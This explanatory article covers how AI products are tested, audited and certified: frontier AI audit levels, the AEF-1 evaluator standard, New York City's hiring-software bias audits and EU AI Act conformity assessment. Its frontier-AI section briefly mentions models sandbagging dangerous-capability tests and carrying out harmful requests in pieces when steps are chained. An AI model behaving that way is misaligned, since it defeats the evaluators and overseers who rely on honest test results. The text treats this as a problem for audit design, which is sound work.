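# How AI products are tested and audited, and who holds the testers to account

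## What testing, auditing and certification of AI mean

AI assurance is work that gives people outside an AI company reason to trust a claim about the company or one of its products. It includes testing a model, checking a company's records against a rulebook and issuing certificates. Assurance providers include government institutes, non-profit research groups, consultancies, certification firms, makers of benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems for comparing models) and bodies that write technical standards.

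A company that buys an AI system can rarely check the seller's claims about it, because the seller holds most of the evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. They focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which they define as those no more than a year behind the best. They have a stake in the argument, since the lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits, and several of the other 47 work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

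### The chain from developer to regulator

Before selling a bank a chatbot that answers customers' questions about accounts, cards and loans, a developer might have its staff ask the chatbot several thousand questions and count the wrong answers. This is an evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. It is internal because the developer employs the testers. If an outside laboratory runs the test, the laboratory is a third party, meaning an assessor that is neither the system's developer nor its customer.

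An audit begins with stated criteria, which may come from a law, a published standard or the developer's own safety policy. The auditor collects evidence, compares it with the criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Suppose the developer's policy requires every new version to pass a set of tests on loan advice before it goes to the bank. An evaluator would run those tests, while an auditor would ask for the past year's release records, check whether any version went out without passing, and might also rerun a few of the tests. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the umbrella term for all such work, and "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run.

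Certification is a formal statement by an outside body, based on this kind of work, that a product or organisation meets a standard. The bank's purchasing department can ask for the certificate instead of reading the report behind it. How much the bank learns from the certificate depends on the standard. If the standard covers how the developer organises its risk management, the bank learns very little about how often the chatbot misquotes an interest rate.

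Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write the criteria that certifiers apply. Much of the text for AI testing is still in draft. The *Outline* of a proposed standard on AI testing from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, asks reviewers whether its general direction is right and whether any sections are missing. An accreditation body officially recognizes that a certification body or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. The regulator enforces the law. A banking supervisor might ask the bank how it checked the chatbot before letting customers use it, and an AI law might put duties directly on the developer.

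Governments also test AI through institutes set up for the purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects these institutes and has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

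ISAE 3000, the accountants' general standard for assurance work other than the audit of financial accounts, defines these roles. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post by the audit firm BABL AI, applies the standard to AI. In the bank's case, the developer is the "responsible party", which owns the thing being examined. The developer or a separate technical expert may measure it against the criteria. The "practitioner" gives the assurance, and the bank is the intended user. The "engaging party" commissions the work, and under the standard this can be the developer, a regulator or somebody else. An assessor can therefore be a third party in the full sense even when the company it assesses appointed it.

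Most testing of frontier models starts inside the companies. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, says that internal teams usually assess what a model can do and then assess the safeguards around it. The report says outsiders may confirm the results, add independence of method or supply missing expertise "where appropriate". Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

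Internal testers have the advantage of being able to look at everything, but their incentives are a problem. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early to keep a launch date. They also cite cases where outside testing helped. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned in September 2026 that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

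### What a clean test proves

Suppose the laboratory puts 300 questions to the bank's chatbot and finds no seriously wrong answer. To draw a conclusion about the failure rate, the laboratory must assume that the trials are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, and that the test questions resemble those customers will ask.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A chatbot that fails once in every hundred uses would give 300 clean answers with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 clean answers, the laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n clean trials exclude failure rates above roughly 3/n at that level of confidence.

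This result is much weaker than it sounds. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass the same test 74% of the time. The laboratory would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. A bank whose customers hold 20,000 conversations a day might accept that rate, which comes to one bad answer every five days. A popular consumer product used 100 million times a day would fail 1,000 times daily at the same rate.

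The assumptions often fail too. Suppose the 300 questions are ten questions, each phrased thirty ways, and the chatbot treats all phrasings of a question alike. The laboratory then has ten independent trials, and ten clean trials exclude only failure rates above about 26%. Making the test resemble real use is even harder, because some users will be fraudsters who hunt for the one phrasing that works. An average over ordinary questions does not measure how well the chatbot resists them. For this, evaluators use red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. A red team that succeeds has shown that a weakness exists, but one that fails has shown only that its members did not find a weakness in the time they had.

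A model that passed a test last month may not pass it today. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a newsletter from the advocacy group Fathom, points out that a model may answer the same question differently after an update, under other settings or by chance. Brundage and colleagues add two reasons a result may be misleading from the start. The developer may have trained the model on the test questions, knowingly or not, or the model may "sandbag", deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. They also suggest that auditors plant marker text in their test sets, so that later checks can show whether a model was trained on them.

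### What the assessor can look at

An assessor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also covers the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input). Grey-box access falls between the two and might include the model's intermediate reasoning text, the raw scores it uses to choose each word, or samples from internal logs.

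The level of access affects what a tester can learn even from a simple refusal. Suppose a black-box tester asks the bank's chatbot for another customer's balance, and the chatbot declines. The tester cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter caught the request, and so cannot predict what will happen if the bank later loosens the filter. An assessor with deeper access can switch off the filters and test the model without them, which gives an idea of the worst case. An assessor with the weights can also retrain the model slightly to see whether this reveals a hidden ability.

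*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research that found black-box access insufficient for many rigorous audits. It adds that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Developers have serious reasons for caution, since stolen weights are a commercial loss and possibly a security problem for others. Brundage and colleagues mention a technical compromise, a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute used secure hardware to let each side keep its secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use. More often, a contract sets the terms of access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the contract should cover access rights, security, independence and legal protection for the evaluator, and a developer that controls the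 evaluator's notes or records too tightly can undermine the assessment's credibility.

An assessor with complete access to one model still can't see most of what the company does. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining a part correctly but drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe several ways this can happen, any of which could affect the bank. The developer may run other systems that nobody outside has tested, such as an internal version of the chatbot with wider permissions. The bank may switch on a new tool after the test, such as one that moves money between accounts, so that the report no longer describes the product in use. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may carry it out in pieces when other software chains many steps together. Or the developer may guard its public interface well but store the model's weights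 badly, so that a thief can run the model without the safeguards the laboratory tested.

An auditor of the organisation has a chance of catching these things by examining release checklists, incident reports and records of who used how much computing power, and by interviewing staff about how decisions get made when a deadline is near. For example, a chatbot may answer well when tested in March, but only someone with the company's records could find out that a manager waived the tests in February.

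Many chatbot sellers license a model from a frontier developer rather than train their own. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a seller is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ so much in depth that Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give. A high level does not mean that the developer is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

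| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor assumes about deception | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; safety documents, decision records, past incidents, staff interviews | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative | $1 million or more |
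| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | The monitoring equipment works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | The company will take every chance to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

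At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The paper acknowledges that some professions would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model under examination is the one customers get. That should expose sloppiness and selective reporting of good results, but probably not a determined fraud. AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment, and at this level someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. AAL-4 is modeled on arms control and intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

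The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an illustration, it suggests counting a company as leading if, in the past year, it has produced a system within three months of the best one then in existence.

They surveyed practice in December 2025 and found that the highest level reached was AAL-1. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at that level. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, and most assessments were one-off snapshots of a model, with little attention to how the company ran. Since then, some developers have begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

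The scheme is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that audits at a higher level reach more accurate conclusions. Its cost figures carry "very high uncertainty". Its timetable also looks optimistic, because it has AAL-3 possibly ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, given heavy investment, while the proposal describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its terms are slightly inconsistent too, since AAL-1 auditors have "black-box" access that includes the model's reasoning text and raw scores, which the glossary classes as grey-box. The column on deception is still useful, even if the rest of the scheme is not adopted, because it requires auditors to state what their conclusions take on trust.

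### AEF-1, a standard for the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues turn to AEF-1 for the conduct of assessors, which they describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, wrote AEF-1 and published it on 4 December 2025 under the title "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Transluce, the non-profit research group that founded and chairs the Forum, calls it "a standard and checklist" on its *Governance* page. In a critical blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) counts twelve member organisations and describes many of them as tied to the AI industry through money and staff.

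AEF-1 deals mainly with independence. The system's provider must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and payment must not depend on the findings. Evaluators choose their own methods and measures and disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the provider. The checklist turns these conditions into questions that evaluators answer about themselves, such as whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the provider or its direct competitors.

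*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes, among other things, the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the company last month, or who is considering a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no to the checklist question. Scientific journals usually ask about past ties as well, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was in job talks with the company. The assessment disclosed the talks, but the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman also observes that the ban on control covers only the company under evaluation. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, though AEF-1 would require the evaluator to disclose any stake that OpenAI held.

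These criticisms of the text are fair, and calling the conditions a minimum only partly answers them, since readers may take a completed checklist as proof of independence. In a later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks for more in the case of embedded evaluators. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them. This covers competitors of the company being evaluated as well, but the letter is not binding.

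### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

A bank that receives a favourable report on its chatbot can learn a lot about the report's worth before reading the results by asking who appointed the assessor, who paid, what the assessor saw, what the public learns, and who can penalise the assessor for bad work.

The first question is who appoints the auditor, because the answer affects the rest of the audit. A developer that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* criticized safety claims about AI for still relying entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies had picked. That overlooks some government testing, but it describes the usual commercial case.

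A fixed fee removes the most obvious incentive to favor a client, but the auditor may still want next year's contract. Financial auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it accounts for 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such a limit, because there are so few frontier companies to audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers a common fund as a way to separate the party that pays from the party that evaluates. The idea has precedents outside AI, including a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

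What the assessor saw limits which of the failures described above they could have caught. Readers can judge this from the kind of access the assessor had, how long the work took and what the company refused to hand over. An assessor who saw a great deal may still be free to publish little of it. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, sometimes do not name the outside evaluators, and that the evaluators' contracts are typically confidential. They propose letting a company's board read the full audit report and giving the public a redacted version or a summary.

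In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can penalize them. Congress created it after the energy company Enron collapsed. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an assessor's accreditation. Without one, a laboratory that passed the bank's chatbot and missed its errors on loan rates might lose a client, or face a lawsuit if its contract allows one, but could otherwise carry on as before.

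## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a yearly independent bias audit to use certain kinds of hiring software. The New York City Council set this requirement in *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) and left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

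### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", which uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The law covers screening as well as the final choice, so it can apply to a program that sorts CVs before anyone reads them.

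Whether an employer needs an audit depends largely on the word "substantially". DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits it to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way. Suppose two employers license the same CV-scoring program. One uses only the score to choose whom to interview, while the other gives the score a weight of 30%, a work sample 30% and an interview 40%. Only the first needs an audit. Employers make this judgement themselves, and applicants cannot see the weights.

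The job must also be linked to an office in the city, even if the employee works remotely. DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) excludes software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied for a particular job.

### Who does the audit

The employer is responsible for the audit and normally hires and pays the auditor. The software vendor may commission the audit instead, which is often more practical because most employers lease their tools and the vendor holds much of the data. Either way, the party that wants to sell or use the tool chooses the auditor.

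The rule defines an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". It disqualifies anyone who has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor also cannot work for the vendor or an employer that wants to use the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently does not count as such an interest. As in AEF-1, the employment ban does not cover past jobs, though past work on the tool still disqualifies an auditor.

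DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The law imposes no duties on auditors, so a careless one faces no penalty under it. A member of the public objected to this in a January 2023 comment on the page for DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

The audit is narrow. For the required calculations, an auditor needs only a list of past applicants with their sex, their race or ethnicity, and the tool's output for each. The auditor does not have to run the software, so the audit requires even less than black-box access. The calculations leave out age and disability, and they do not test whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

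The employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website, including the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the figures for each group. It does not have to send the audit to DCWP, and the city keeps no public register. Applicants who live in the city must receive notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool on them. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the rule does not require the employer to provide one.

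A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate. They add that it is unclear whether the law counts violations by system, applicant or job posting, so the actual liability is uncertain.

### The impact ratio

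For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its members who go through to the next stage. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply, and the tool selects 40 men and 24 women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the impact ratio for women is:

0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

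American employment regulators have traditionally compared this number with 0.80. Under their "four-fifths rule", a lower ratio is evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

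In a group this small, a few selections can change the result. If the tool had selected 26 women instead of 24, the ratio would have been 0.81. Even if the tool treated men and women alike, a gap at least as wide as the one in the example would appear by chance about one time in six. DCWP does not require statistical significance and leaves the auditor to decide whether there is enough data.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.30, may keep using the tool once it has posted the result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a low ratio on a public website could help somebody suing under them. Pressure to act on an audit's findings therefore has to come from applicants, bad publicity and other regulators.

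The auditor must calculate the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. DCWP's rule shows why combinations matter with an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women compared with men is 0.82, just above the four-fifths line, but the ratio for Asian women compared with the highest-scoring groups is 0.33. The second ratio is based on only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored well.

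When a tool scores applicants, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate" for each group, the share of its members who score above the median of all applicants. This measure can miss disparities in who gets interviewed. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men, the published audit will not show this. Gerchick and colleagues count this kind of mismatch between the measure and how a tool is used among the main weaknesses of the audits they read.

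### Pooled and missing data

An employer with few applicants may not have enough data for a meaningful audit, so the rule lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide what happens at any one company. Suppose the employer in the example (A) pools its data with a larger employer (B) whose use of the tool produces equal rates.

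| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 200 of 400 (50%) | 210 of 420 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 240 of 500 (48%) | 234 of 500 (46.8%) | 0.975 |

Employer A can post the pooled figure of 0.975, and an applicant to A will learn nothing about its own ratio of 0.75.

Pooling data from several employers can also show a disparity that none of them has individually. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply to a warehouse that selects half of its applicants, while 20 men and 80 women apply to a law firm that selects a tenth. Each employer selects men and women at the same rate. Together they select 42 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, so the pooled ratio is 0.43. The disparity comes entirely from women applying more often to the more selective employer.

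The ratios can also be wrong because some applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor must report how many there are, but leaves them out of the ratios and may not use software to guess the missing details. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women and the tool selected five of them, the true ratio would be 0.68. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often determine whether a tool met the four-fifths rule.

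Auditors are also allowed to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because results for such small groups are erratic. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, auditors left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

### How many employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues studied how the law was working in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up largely of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers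 to ask what the students had missed.

Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. However, 124 had no job open in the city, so they had no reason to post a notice at the time. Among the other 267, the researchers found 14 audits and 12 notices. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also leans towards professional jobs. Even so, the search was probably more thorough than most applicants would manage, and the students found it slow and frustrating.

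The study could not establish whether these figures reflect widespread disobedience. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might use one but have decided, perhaps correctly, that the law does not cover it. It might also be breaking the law, either by not having an audit or by not publishing it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

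The compliance rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many employers the law covers. If a tenth of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used a covered tool, the 14 audits would mean that about half of the covered employers complied. If four-fifths did, the rate would be about 7%. Only 26 employers answered the emails, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply to them. One employer said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

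Later searches found more audits, but not many. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), searched for over a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. They also found that employers or auditors sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

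### What the auditors said

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), a companion to the Cornell study, draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. It concludes that the law failed to create an effective system of audits. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The paper identifies four roles that auditors play.

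The study has limits. Some auditors with published audits declined to take part, and some of the researchers had sent comments to the city while it was writing the rules. But the interviews help explain why only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then chosen not to post it.

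The most likely explanation is that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones. A company that posts a ratio of 0.60 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, and it may never be fined if it posts nothing. Wright and colleagues say their data fit this explanation but cannot prove it. They found one employer that, before their study began, had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80. The employer may have taken it down because it stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when they asked.

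### The state's audit of the city

That fine depends on DCWP enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how DCWP had enforced it from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

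The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures and tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general information line. Three-quarters of the test calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells help with audits of hiring software, so it gains from stricter enforcement.

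Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received very few. Misrouted calls may partly explain this, but the law's design probably matters more. Applicants can't complain about a missing notice unless they know that software scored them, and they were supposed to learn that from the notice.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies whose audits researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had already located, and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. In its review, DCWP had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

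The gap between one and 17 is strong evidence that the city's checks were superficial. It does not show how many employers break the law, because the 17 are potential violations that nobody has fully investigated. The comparison also leaves out employers that published no audit, since all 32 companies had published one.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the cases the Comptroller had identified. Those refusals weaken the rest of its reply, because an agency that waits for complaints will struggle to know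 whether non-compliance is widespread.

### Changes in 2026

The city's attitude to enforcement has since changed more than the law. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner early in 2026. The agency now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. Most of the initiatives the warning describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, but it also advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. At the time of a council hearing on AI in October, Levine was stressing enforcement of existing laws, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports.

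The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. In August 2026 the agency's web page on Local Law 144 still described the original duties of a yearly audit, a public summary and a notice.

Other places have been slow to copy the audit requirement. Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own rules on hiring tools, which take effect in October 2027, but Cunningham and Witt note that it chose written notices over compulsory bias audits. Employers there can still gain from testing their tools, because courts may consider evidence of such tests when judging discrimination claims.

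## The European Union's AI Act: standards bodies and notified bodies

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes hiring software as "high-risk" and requires much more of its makers than New York's law does. The maker of a program that ranks CVs must manage the risks it creates, check the quality of its training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy. None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, the National Law Review reports. They will start on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products such as medical devices, according to Leaseurope, the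 leasing industry's European association.

### From classification to the CE marking

The Act borrows its procedure from EU product safety law, the source of the CE marking on toys and medical devices. The company that puts a product on the market, which the Act calls the provider, has to show through a conformity assessment that the product meets the legal requirements. Two products illustrate how this works: the CV-ranking program and a face-recognition system that compares people entering a football stadium with a list of banned supporters.

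The provider first works out whether its product is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs outside assessment under other EU law. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list leaves out systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as software that unlocks a phone by checking its owner's face.

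A provider in a listed area may still decide that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must record its reasons and register the system, although the Omnibus reduced the information it has to enter. The CV-ranking program doesn't qualify for this exemption because it profiles individuals.

Next the provider assembles the technical documentation, which describes the system's purpose, design, training data, test results and known limits. The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data handling and incident reports. After the conformity assessment, the provider signs a declaration that the product complies, affixes the CE marking and enters the system in an EU database. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus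 on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of the CE marking as one "by which a provider indicates" that the system conforms. Because the marking is the provider's own statement, a buyer cannot assume from it that anyone else has examined the product.

After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the file, test the system and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. The provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as one. A CV-ranking program that retrains itself every month in the way its file describes can therefore stay on sale without a new assessment, but it would probably need one if it started scoring video interviews.

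### When a notified body has to be involved

For most uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, nobody outside the company has to check the system before it goes on sale. *Article 43*, published by the European Commission, requires providers in seven of the eight areas to follow "internal control", which involves no outside body. Biometrics is the only area where the provider may need a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state designates to carry out conformity assessments.

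| | CV-ranking program | Stadium face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Area in Annex III | Employment | Biometrics |
| Who assesses it | The provider | A notified body, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications |
| What the assessor examines | Its own quality system and technical file | The provider's quality system and technical file |
| Who can check it after sale | Market surveillance authority | Market surveillance authority |

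Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the short internal control procedure, in which the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and checks its design and development process. An honest provider may learn a lot from doing this carefully, but a careless one can quickly reach the same conclusion, and an outsider would discover the carelessness only if an authority asked for the documentation.

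The exception for biometrics may also shrink. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance with the law they cover once the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. If the stadium system's provider applies such standards in full, it too may choose internal control. A notified body must be involved if the standards don't exist, if the provider applies only part of them, or if the Commission cites them with a relevant restriction, though the Commission could also fill the gap with its own specifications. The people who write the standards therefore influence both what compliance means and how much outside checking takes place.

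If the police, immigration authorities or an EU institution wanted the same face-recognition system, the market surveillance authority would act as the notified body. When AI is part of a regulated product, the maker follows the procedure that already applies to that product, which for many medical devices means assessment by a notified body. If the product's rules let the maker skip outside assessment by following product standards, it can still do so, provided it also applies standards or specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

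The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas. It would have to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. For now, an independent auditor in New York would check a few ratios for the CV-ranking program. The EU's requirements cover far more, but no auditor would check whether the program meets them.

### How notified bodies are designated, paid and supervised

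Many notified bodies are commercial certification firms that already inspect machinery or medical devices. A firm that wants to assess AI systems applies to its country's notifying authority, usually with an accreditation certificate as evidence of competence. The authority examines the application and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object.

The Act requires a notified body to have enough permanent staff with relevant technical and legal knowledge. The body must be independent of the provider it assesses and of that provider's competitors, which is stricter than the AEF-1 checklist. It may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement, and it must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability.

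The provider may choose any notified body in the EU and pays its fees, much as employers and vendors in New York choose and pay their auditors. The main difference is that a notifying authority supervises the notified body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. A notified body that breaches its duties can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

A notified body also has better access than most of today's evaluators of frontier AI. It can examine the training and test data, ask for further tests and run tests itself. If these are not enough, it can request access to the trained model, including its parameters. A certificate for a system on the Annex III list lasts at most four years, after which the body must reassess the system.

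Member states have been slow to build this system. They were supposed to name their national authorities by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that some had not formally done so a week before the deadline. Without a notifying authority, a country cannot designate notified bodies. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in October 2025 of a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, but the preamble to the Omnibus supports their warning by listing the late arrival of national assessment frameworks among the reasons for amending the Act.

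The Omnibus lets firms apply once for designation under several laws. It also lets bodies already designated under product safety laws assess AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin. The temporary power will help makers who want an early assessment, but the bodies will still need full designation by the time most of the work arrives. *Article 35* of the Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of designated bodies, so a buyer can check whether the body named on a certificate is authorised to issue it.

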